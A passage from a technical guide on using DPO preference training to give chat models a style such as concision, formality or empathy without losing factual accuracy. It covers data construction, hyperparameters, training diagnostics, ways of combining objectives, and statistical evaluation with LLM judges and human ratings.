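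| Rejected | I'm so sorry about your father. With all that going on, anyone could lose track of a return. You're right that the return period is 60 days, so you have two weeks left. Our support team can send you a label. | 41 |

The replies have the same length and the same sympathy, so neither predicts the label. But this pair alone does not train the model to comfort anyone, and many pairs like it could train the model to contradict every user. The dataset needs at least four kinds:

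| User's message | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Upset, with a false belief | Comforts and corrects | Comforts and agrees |
| Upset, with a true belief | Comforts and confirms | Comforts and wrongly contradicts |
| Upset, with a false belief | Comforts and corrects | Corrects coldly |
| Calm, with a factual question | Answers directly | Gives the same answer with needless sympathy |

*FIGS* (2026) uses the first kind of contrast to test LLM judges. The two replies in each of its 50 pairs share a warm opening and the same reasoning but reach opposite conclusions, and one reply simply sides with the user. An existing sycophancy scorer flagged both replies in 48 pairs, so it could not tell comfort from agreement. The judge developed for *FIGS* flagged 96% of the agreeing replies and none of the others. A developer who uses a judge to label empathy pairs should first test it on a set like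 this.

It is less certain whether such pairs work in DPO training. One experiment in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs built by inferring from human replies whether a response should endorse the user's actions. The model learned to rank the pairs, but on one of the test sets it endorsed users' actions about as often as before training. Its verdicts on individual prompts did change, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

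According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, OLMo 3's preference data favoured accuracy over agreement. Among pairs in which only one response agreed with the user, the agreeing response was chosen 87% of the time when the user was right and 11% when the user was wrong. The model still became more likely to abandon correct answers after training on this data. These pairs made up only about 2% of the dataset, so a few good pairs may not outweigh the effect of the rest.

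*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning that made four models both warmer and safer, with a modest drop on MMLU. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation directions corresponding to warmth and to compliance with unsafe requests started out close together, and training moved them apart. The result shows that a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant, although complying with an unsafe request is different from accepting a false belief.

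### Accuracy tests on emotional prompts

A developer can adapt the *Nature* method by choosing questions with known answers and asking each in four forms: alone, with an expression of sadness, with a wrong belief, and with both. The original and trained models should answer the same set. Including some correct beliefs helps catch a model that has learned to contradict people.

The set of questions has to be fairly large. With 500 questions, a rise in errors from 10% to 17.4% is more than three times the standard error of the difference, if the two sets of answers vary independently. With 100, it is only about one and a half times and could easily be chance. Several hundred questions about a company's own policies may be hard to find, but each fact can appear in several differently worded questions. The developer should then count the facts as well as the questions when judging how reliable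 the result is.

General benchmarks can't replace a test built for this purpose, since the warm models in the *Nature* study kept most of their scores on them. Shi and colleagues built one called EmoFact, which puts factual questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages.

### Factual pairs in the training data

Mixing factual examples into the data could limit the damage, and the experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support for this. Its 4,803 prompts covered mathematics, medicine, law, safety and other subjects as well as emotional support. In the version with varied tone, only 17% of the replies were warm, and 15% were firm replies to prompts that invited sycophancy.

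Both versions avoided most of the losses that the general conversations had caused. Llama's score on school mathematics had fallen by 14 points after training on those conversations, but changed by no more than 2 points with either new version. The firm examples had a limited effect on sycophancy. Llama resisted it in 3.7% of test cases before training, 3.7% after the warm version and 9.6% after the varied one. The varied version lowered Llama's programming score by 11 points.

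These results come from SFT. A developer using DPO has to make the two responses in a pair differ in their facts, because a pair with the same correct fact on both sides does little to improve accuracy. It is more useful to pair a correct answer with a plausible wrong one in the same tone, on the subjects where users are most likely to be upset. The evaluation should use different facts from the training pairs, since a model that has memorised the shop's return period may still agree with a user who is wrong about its delivery times.

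## Running the training and combining several style properties

### Whether to run SFT first

OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the chosen responses before DPO, on the grounds that the model will then already recognise the right patterns. SFT makes replies in the wanted style more likely before DPO starts. OpenAI gives no figures for the benefit.

SFT can also produce much of the desired style before DPO starts. If 90% of the chosen responses are formal and SFT reproduces that share, DPO starts from a model that is already 90% formal, and raising the log-odds by 1 nat brings it to 96%. A developer should therefore measure the style after SFT, because the model may need only a short DPO run or none.

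*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* compared the possible orders of SFT and DPO on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

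The study is weak evidence about tone. The best result came from DPO after nearly complete SFT, but all four results are within 0.6 points of each other, and each comes from a single run. The task also makes SFT and DPO unusually alike, since the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was the wrong label. The loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, so the runs may not have used standard DPO.

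In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran DPO before SFT instead of after it. They started with models that already followed instructions, trained a persona with DPO, and then ran SFT on texts in which the model described itself or talked to itself in character. A model that can already write in roughly the right style does not seem to need SFT first.

A developer can check this by sampling several replies to each of 50 prompts, with no instruction about style. If the wanted style appears in some of them, DPO can start at once. If it almost never appears, one pass of SFT on the chosen responses is worth trying, if they are good enough to imitate. The SFT model then becomes the reference model, and new rejected responses should come from it, since its replies may no longer resemble the old ones.

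### Full training or a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter needs much less memory than full training, which changes all of a model's weights. In the GPT-2 study, full training was clearly better, reaching 89.2% after three passes of SFT, compared with 86.3% for the best of three adapter sizes. The adapters didn't save time, because computation, not memory, limited the speed on that hardware.

Style training requires a smaller change to the model than teaching it a new task, and adapters have been enough in practice. Maiya and colleagues used them to train 11 personas in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. An adapter is also easy to remove if the style turns out badly.

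DPO needs log-probabilities from both the policy and the reference model. When training an adapter, the software can get the reference log-probabilities by switching the adapter off. When training all the weights, it can compute them once for every pair before the first update, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this.

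### Starting values

The four published recipes differ widely, and only the one from Maiya and colleagues was made for style. *Olmo 3* gives settings for its 7-billion-parameter chat model, and *GAW-PO* (2026) adapts them to ordinary DPO, which has no length normalisation. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small general model.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Beta | Pairs per step | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
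| *Olmo 3*, length-normalised | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| *GAW-PO* | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 128 | 1 |
| *SmolLM2* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 128 | 2 |
| Maiya and colleagues, LoRA rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 32 | not given |

The paper gives the last learning rate as 5⁻⁵, presumably a misprint. This rate is much higher than the others because adapters usually need larger steps.

The batch sizes are too large for a small dataset. Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs give about 2,000 steps at 128 pairs each, but 1,000 style pairs would give only eight. With 16 pairs per step and two passes, they would give 125 steps, close to the 100 in OpenAI's demonstration. A reasonable first run would use 16 pairs per step, a beta of 0.1, and a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of steps to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for full training or 5 × 10⁻⁵ for an adapter.

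These are only starting points. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and beta. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. The worst combinations made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

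Settings that worked well for one model size or dataset often did not work well for another. The best combination of settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of those compared at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion, the best combination for one preference dataset was the worst for another. The best learning rate also depended on the task. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

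Mahadik and colleagues found that checkpoints about 30% of the way through training already ranked the combinations much as the final models did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.90. They ran each combination only once, and their chat scores measure general quality, not a particular tone. Still, the result suggests that a developer can save compute by trying three learning rates, each about three times the last, with two values of beta, and finishing only the two or three most promising runs. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow.

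A low beta can break a model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model trained at a beta of 0.05 began to count ("1, 2, 3, ...") or repeat itself at the end of its responses. Raising beta to 0.2 solved the problem.

### Reading the training curves

A developer should watch five signals, on the training pairs and on at least 100 pairs held back from training.

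| Signal | Healthy | Failing | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Starts at 0.693 and falls gradually | Starts elsewhere | Check that the policy and reference model are identical and get the same text |
| Reward margin | Grows on training and held-out pairs | Grows only on training pairs | Use an earlier checkpoint or add prompts |
| Pairs ranked correctly | Rises over much of the run | Near 100% almost at once | Look for a feature that gives the label away |
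| Log-probabilities | Chosen steady or rising, rejected falling | Both fall steeply | Lower the learning rate or add a likelihood term |
| Length of sampled replies | Changes only as the pairs intend | Climbs, or drops until facts go missing | Correct the lengths in the pairs |

**Loss.** The loss should start at 0.693, its value when the margin is zero. Any other starting value points to an error in the set-up, such as a reference model that received a different system prompt. If the loss stays at 0.693, the learning rate is probably too low or there are too few steps.

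A very fast fall in the loss is also a bad sign. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but the model remained easy to trick into harmful answers. When the model wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly and the model became much safer. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own by a wide margin, which suggests the model had learned to distinguish the two sources. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the source of the responses made little difference to scores on five standard benchmarks, so such tests may not reveal the problem.

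The held-out loss can show when one run begins to overfit, but it is a poor way to choose between runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest held-out loss were never close to the best, and for the smallest model they gave the worst chat quality. This is partly because the loss formula includes beta, so the same change in the model gives different losses at different betas.

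The reward margin depends on beta, so runs with different betas should be compared after dividing the margin by beta. The margin can widen through a change in the log-probability of either the chosen or the rejected response, so both log-probabilities need to be on the same chart as the margin.

Most software measures how many pairs are ranked correctly using reward accuracy, which compares the implicit rewards of the two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the responses, which tends to favour short ones even before training.

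In *Self-Explore* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, accuracy soon approached 100%, compared with 60–70% in the original DPO paper. *Self-Explore* suggests this happened because different models had written the chosen and rejected solutions and because there were few distinct questions.

High accuracy can be harmless in style training, because formal and casual replies are easy to tell apart. The test pairs described earlier, which differ in only one feature, can show whether the model has also learned something unintended, such as a preference for replies of a certain length.

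The cue that gives away the preferred answer can also be in the prompt. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 correctly labelled multiple-choice questions, each with a cue that always pointed to the right answer. When the cue was changed to point to a wrong option, the model trained with a beta of 0.05 picked that option 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% when there was no cue. With a beta of 0.1, the figures were 61.9% and 14.0%. In the same way, if every upset customer in a dataset writes "disappointed", the model may learn to show sympathy only when it sees that word.

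The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often fall together, as *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For style training, a small drop for the chosen responses is tolerable, but a steep one is more worrying. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports on 16 DPO configurations for models that carry out customer-service tasks. It found that whether the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed positive was a better guide to the best checkpoint than the margin or the ranking accuracy. Those tasks have a correct action at each step, so requiring a positive reward is probably stricter than style training needs.

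In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the likelihood term described earlier kept DPO from driving both probabilities to zero. Maiya and colleagues gave such a term a weight of 0.1 and also used a per-token KL penalty.

**Length of sampled replies.** The other four signals are computed on fixed texts, so they don't measure what the model now writes. The developer should have the model answer the same 100 prompts at the start and after every tenth of the run, with a token limit high enough not to cut replies off. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 75 tokens, the average of 100 replies has a standard error of 7.5 tokens, so a change of five tokens could be chance. Reading 20 of the replies each time will also reveal any repetition or stock phrases.

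### Putting all three properties in the chosen response

For a product with one house style, the simplest approach is to write chosen responses that are concise, in the right register, and empathetic when the user is upset. The writer then resolves any conflict between these properties in each response, for example by giving an upset customer only one sentence of sympathy.

Each rejected response should ideally have only one fault. If every rejected response is wordy, stiff and cold, the model can rank the pairs by whichever fault is easiest to detect. In a set of 1,200 prompts, 300 rejected responses could be wordy, 300 in the wrong register and 300 cold. The other 300 prompts could cover exceptions such as safety warnings and bereavement.

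If two properties favor the same response in every training pair, the data has no examples of one property taking priority over the other, as *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. A developer can add pairs in which the properties conflict. For an upset customer's prompt, the chosen response could include a sentence of sympathy, and the rejected one could be shorter and colder. The preference could be reversed for a calm customer's prompt.

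### Mixing pairs for single properties

A developer may instead have a separate dataset for each property and train on all of them together. This is convenient, but the unintended differences in one dataset can work against the purpose of another.

Suppose the chosen response averages 40 tokens longer than the rejected one in the empathy pairs and 60 tokens shorter in the concision pairs. In an equal mixture, the average difference is (40 − 60) / 2 = −10 tokens, a weak push towards brevity. If the chosen response is longer in every empathy pair and shorter in every concision pair, the shorter response is chosen exactly half the time, so length alone no longer predicts the preference.

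| Mixture | Average difference in length | Pairs in which the shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Half empathy, half concision | −10 tokens | 50% |
| 30% empathy, 70% concision | −30 tokens | 70% |
| Half and half, with lengths matched in the empathy pairs | −30 tokens | 75%, counting ties as half |

Using more concision pairs restores the signal but leaves fewer examples of empathy, and those examples still favour longer replies. Matching the lengths in the empathy pairs triples the average difference without changing the mixture. One way to match them is to put a polite but empty sentence in the rejected response where the chosen one has sympathy:

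| Mark | Response | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | I'm sorry, that's hard news so close to the party. Your parcel is delayed and will arrive on Friday. You can cancel it for a full refund. | 27 |
| Rejected | Thank you for getting in touch with us about this. Your parcel is delayed and will arrive on Friday. You can cancel it for a full refund. | 27 |

This pair favours sympathy over a stock opening, which also helps with concision.

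The length differences in the unmatched mixture cancel completely only if the empathy and concision pairs use similar prompts. If all the empathy prompts come from upset customers and all the concision prompts from calm ones, the model can learn to write 40 more tokens for upset customers and 60 fewer for calm ones. The developer may want this, but the extra 40 tokens should then be a deliberate choice.

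### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, combine objectives in the loss. Their method, MODPO, first trains a reward model for one property and then runs a modified DPO on pairs for the other. If m is the ordinary reward margin, w is the weight of the property in the pairs, and d is the chosen response's score on the other property minus the rejected response's, the loss for two properties is:

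MODPO loss = −log σ( [m − (1 − w) × d] / w )

Suppose the pairs are for concision, the reward model scores empathy, and w is 0.5. At the start of training, m is 0. If the concise response scores 0.4 lower on empathy than the wordy one, the sum inside σ is 0.4 and the gradient weight is 0.40. If it scores 0.4 higher, the weight is 0.60. Pairs in which the concise response is also more empathetic therefore count for more, which reduces the pressure on the model to lose empathy as it becomes more concise.

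Zhou and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness. With simulated preferences, it gave better trade-offs than mixing the two sets of pairs or merging two separately trained models. It was also at least as good as reinforcement learning with several rewards, and training took 4.0 GPU hours per model instead of 13.8. All the evaluations were automatic. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that the method needs a new model for each choice of weights. It also needs a reliable reward model for empathy, which is difficult to build.

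### Keeping the style adjustable with a system prompt

If several clients or channels share one model, a single fixed style is not enough. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) trains the model to take its style from the system prompt. A teacher model writes two responses to the same request, aiming for different scores on a written style guide. Each pair then appears twice in the data, once with a system prompt that asks for the first response's style and once with a prompt that asks for the second's. The response that matches the prompt is labelled as chosen and the other as rejected.

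The dataset had 900 examples, covering four style guides at three levels each. Gallego trained LoRA adapters for one pass and used an LLM judge to score the results from 0 to 100. The table shows how often the score fell in the range specified in the system prompt.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 52% | 78% |
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% |
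| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% |

All five models improved, but the test used the same system prompts as the training data, so it does not show whether the models would follow a new style description. The styles were also literary, such as absurd or ornate prose. The middle range was wide, from 40 to 92.5.

Swapping the labels also makes every feature equally common among chosen and rejected responses overall, so the pairs do not train a general habit of using emojis or making promises. However, the model can still learn to associate a feature with one system prompt. If the formal responses also happen to make more promises, the model will learn to promise more whenever a client asks for formality.

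Gallego left control of several attributes at once to future work. The system prompt could have one line each for concision, formality and empathy, and each preference pair could change one line while keeping the other two fixed. Other methods let the user specify how much of each objective they want. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a 2024 method that puts a target level for each objective in the prompt, and *One Model for All* (2026) aims to train a single model that users can steer between objectives such as helpfulness and conciseness.

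Whatever the format, the product has to use the same prompts as in training. In the study of customer-service agents, an adapter lowered the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296 when it was used with a prompt that was absent from its training.

### Merging separate adapters

A developer can also train one adapter per property and add their changes to the original weights:

merged weights = original weights + a × concision change + b × formality change + c × empathy change

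The developer can adjust the numbers a, b and c without retraining, which makes merging attractive for experiments. Each adapter stores its change as the product of two small matrices. The developer should add the products, because averaging the small matrices separately gives a different result.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 ways of merging models with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They favour merging, and their own merging method did 2–5% better than mixing data and 1–3% better than other merging methods. Zhou and colleagues found simple merging worse than MODPO, which is consistent with these results, but neither study covers style. Maiya and colleagues also merged two adapters, though both were for the same persona.

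The conflict over length remains when adapters are merged. An adapter trained on empathy pairs that aren't matched for length will tend to lengthen replies, and one trained on the concision pairs will shorten them, so merging the two can weaken both effects. The empathy pairs therefore need to be matched for length here too.

None of these studies compares the approaches on concision, formality and empathy together. For one fixed style, chosen responses with all three properties are the best place to start, because they need no extra model and anyone can read a pair to see which compromise the model will learn from it. Pairs with swapped labels are better when the style must vary between clients.

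## Measuring whether the style changed and the content did not

The developer needs to test the finished model on prompts that were not used to train it or choose a checkpoint. The old and new models both answer these prompts, with the system prompt that the product will use, and the developer compares the replies.

### A test plan in three parts

Suppose an online shop has trained its model to be friendlier. Its plan could look like this:

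| Part | Prompts | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted style | 300 new customer questions, some on topics absent from the training data | Friendliness, from 0 to 4 | A mean gain of at least 0.3 |
| What should stay the same | The same 300, plus standard benchmarks | Required facts, length, refusals, promises, agreement with false claims | At most 3 percentage points fewer complete replies |
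| Where the style should not apply | 100 prompts about bereavement, injury or fraud, or with a strict output format | Calm tone, correct format | No worse than the old model |

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Testing the original model with the style specified in its system prompt also helps. If it does as well as the trained model, the training was unnecessary.

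The final test needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eight system prompts on random sets of 20 test items. Picking the one with the highest score missed the best prompt 43% of the time. Choosing among eight checkpoints this way carries the same risk.

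### Counts and classifiers

Token counts are exact and easy to compute, but their mean can hide changes in reply length. If 90 of 100 replies shrink from 100 tokens to 60 and the other ten grow to 460, the mean is still 100. The median falls to 60, and the 95th percentile rises to 460. Borisov and colleagues report medians for this reason and recommend adding percentiles to detect occasional very long replies.

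They also report each type of prompt separately, which shows where a model needs work in a way that a single score would not. GPT-5.2 typically wrote 190 characters more than necessary when the request was unclear, but only 21 more when the user wanted one line of code. GPT-4 typically wrote 44 more for unclear requests and 81.5 more for one line of code.

Their measure sets negative values to zero, so a reply that is too short gets a perfect score. *ConCISE* needs no reference answer, since it measures how far a language model can compress a reply without losing its meaning. But its only standard is the reply itself, so it can't detect a missing fact either. Both measures need a separate check of the content.

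A style classifier can score thousands of replies quickly. It should not be the classifier that selected the training pairs, because the chat model may have learned that classifier's mistakes. Before relying on the classifier, the developer can check whether it responds to style or to length by running it on the test pairs described earlier, which differ in only one property.

### What LLM judges favour

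*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of equally good responses that differed in formatting or length. In the table, a score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the response with Markdown or the longer response.

| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
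| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 formatting pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges varied more in their preference for length. Claude slightly preferred shorter responses, but this was measured on only 50 pairs and could be chance. When the shorter response was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

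In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features can make a judge choose the worse response. They took pairs that people had labelled, added a feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Emotional tone | Sycophancy |
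|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 45.4% |

Emotional tone is the closest of these features to warmth, and it misled the general-purpose models less than length or formatting did. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did worst. Some of the changes in verdict are noise, since across all 12 features tested, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

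The judges in both studies are older models, so a developer should repeat these tests on the judge they use. A few dozen pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting, length or warmth are enough to reveal a strong bias.

Asking a judge about one property at a time makes its verdict easier to interpret. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. Much of their disagreement was about which attributes mattered. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness, so its overall verdict could favour a warm reply with a mistake in it.

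Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%, so a general question about accuracy is a poor test of whether the facts stayed the same. For empathy, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* found that experts agree most on clear, observable behaviours, and that LLM judges are generally reliable where experts are. It is therefore better to ask a judge whether the reply names the customer's feeling than whether the reply is empathetic.

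Each pair should go to the judge in both orders, without labels showing which model is new. Soumik combined this with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reached only 71% even with the best combination.

### Length-controlled win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what it would be if both models wrote responses of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

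log-odds of a win = model effect + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt effect

The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. After the regression is fitted, the win rate is recalculated with the length term set to zero.

Suppose the new model has a model effect of 0.2, c is 1, and its reply to a prompt is one standard deviation shorter. Leaving out the prompt effect, the log-odds of winning are 0.2 − 0.76 = −0.56, which is a 36% chance. Removing the length term, −0.76, raises the log-odds to 0.2 and the chance of winning to 55%.

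Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed and comparing it with its own standard responses:

| Instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The concise version still loses after the correction for length. Either some of the length bias remains or the shorter responses left out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that changing the requested length could shift one model's length-corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

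In empathy training, the length correction helps show whether warm replies win only because they are longer. It suits concision training less well, because if every new reply is much shorter than the old one, the regression has no pairs of similar length to fit and must extrapolate. The correction also removes from the score any benefit users get from brevity itself. It doesn't correct for other biases, such as a judge's preference for Markdown.

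### Human ratings

A more general correction uses human ratings of some of the replies. Arawjo applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that estimates a judge's error from a random sample with human scores. In its simplest form:

corrected gain = judge's mean gain on all prompts + mean of (human gain − judge's gain) on the rated prompts

Arawjo demonstrates this with simulated scores for an app that gives feedback on practice job interviews, whose developer has asked the model to make the feedback plainer and shorter. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gave longer replies higher scores and found a change of −0.08. Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings of 15 replies from each version gave a gain of 1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32, and didn't require anyone to identify the length bias first.

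Before the correction, this judge's scores had agreed closely with the human ones (0.83, where 1 is perfect). Raw scores can produce false findings even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rubric scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, because when a judge has little random error, even a small, consistent bias can look statistically significant.

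Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per version. The rater must score both versions' replies to the same randomly chosen prompts, and the developer must not use those prompts to adjust the judge's instructions. The judge then makes the human ratings go further:

effective number of ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of prompts with human ratings, N is the total number of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With 50 rated prompts out of 500 and a ρ² of 0.6, the estimate is about as precise as one from 109 human ratings alone. If ρ² is below 0.2, the judge adds little.

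People can also compare the old and new replies directly. Raters should see the replies in random order, without model names, and answer separate questions about style and usefulness. This doesn't remove every bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, people favoured longer responses by 12.9% and LLM judges by 17.3%. The result also needs an error range. If the new model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50% to 69%.

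### How much a small test can show

In OpenAI's demonstration, the mean gain on 50 prompts was 0.45 points. OpenAI did not report how much the gain varied between prompts. If the standard deviation was 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 / √50 = 0.113, and the 95% interval is 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.113, or about 0.23 to 0.67. The gain is then unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since the upper end of the interval is almost three times the lower end.

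The calculation uses the difference between the two models on each prompt, so variation that affects both equally cancels out. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test prompts, when a test has fewer than 100 items. These intervals were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a given gain:

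N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gain)²

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false findings, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the requirements are:

| Gain to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 126 |
| 0.1 | about 500 |

A test with 50 prompts can reliably detect only gains of about 0.32 or more, so finding no significant change in something that should have stayed the same is weak evidence that it didn't change.

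Sampling several replies to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the variation between a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation between questions. In the example, the variance is 0.8² = 0.64. If 0.40 of that comes from sampling, averaging four replies per prompt from each model reduces the variance to 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34. Detecting a gain of 0.1 then takes about 270 prompts instead of 500.

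Extra replies or reworded prompts don't make up for a narrow range of topics. When Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring leaderboard ranks, up from four. OpenAI's 50 test prompts were nearly all versions of one question, so the interval of 0.23 to 0.67 is weak evidence about other topics.

### Checking that the content survived

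Before reading any replies, the developer lists the facts a good reply to each test prompt must contain. For the customer returning headphones, these are the 30-day limit, the label, the charging case and the £4 charge. A person or an LLM judge then answers a yes-or-no question about each fact in both replies, such as "Does the reply say that postage costs £4?" A second list should cover what must not appear, such as a promise the shop can't keep.

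The useful prompts are those where only one model's reply is complete. Suppose that on 12 of 300 prompts, the new model leaves out a fact that the old one included, and on six others, the reverse happens. The estimated net loss is 2 percentage points, below the 3-point limit in the shop's plan, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the true loss could exceed the limit. Reading the 12 incomplete replies may show a pattern, such as the new model leaving out a charge whenever the customer is upset.

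Accuracy also needs testing with and without emotional context, as in the *Nature* study of warm models, to compare how much the emotion changes each model's error rate. If adding sadness raises the old model's error rate from 10% to 12% and the new model's from 11% to 19%, the new model is only 1 point worse on plain questions but 7 points worse on sad ones.

Standard benchmarks such as IFEval and MMLU check for broader damage to instruction-following and knowledge. The original and tuned models need the same token limit and the same method for extracting answers, or a change in wordiness can look like a change in knowledge.

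The developer should read each score separately. In one experiment by Curci and colleagues, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks by 0.54 points. Its IFEval score rose by 9.1 points, so the other six scores fell by an average of 0.9 points.

### Why unchanged benchmark scores do not rule out harm

Many benchmarks ask for a single letter, number or short phrase. A style that ruins a long reply may have no effect on such a short answer. These benchmarks also rarely include upset customers or a company's own policies.

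In a student project for a Stanford course, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) used DPO to make persuasive, authoritative and sycophantic versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that they had first trained with SFT. A larger model wrote the chosen responses in each style, and the rejected responses came from an existing dataset.

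The table compares the SFT model with the three versions. The win rate is how often a reward model scores a model's response above the response from the original model before SFT. QuAC tests question answering in a conversation. The average covers these two benchmarks and three others.

| Version | Win rate | MMLU | QuAC | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 47.8 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
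| Persuasive | 40% | 47.0 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| Authoritative | 54% | 46.0 | 25.6 | 48.8 |
| Sycophantic | 26% | 46.9 | 26.9 | 49.0 |

The sycophantic version lost less than a point on MMLU. But when asked how to apply a function to every item in a Python list, it surrounded the correct answer with praise and included "You're absolutely right", although the user had not claimed anything. The persuasive version's benchmark average hardly changed, but one of its replies included the sentence "I've done it countless times" and gave no code or technical detail.

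The "accuracy" in the project's headline figures is the share of the other models in the study that each version beat. It falls from 0.78 to 0.30 for the authoritative version. These figures make the losses look much larger than they are, because a small drop in score can greatly change a model's ranking when the models score within a few points of one another.

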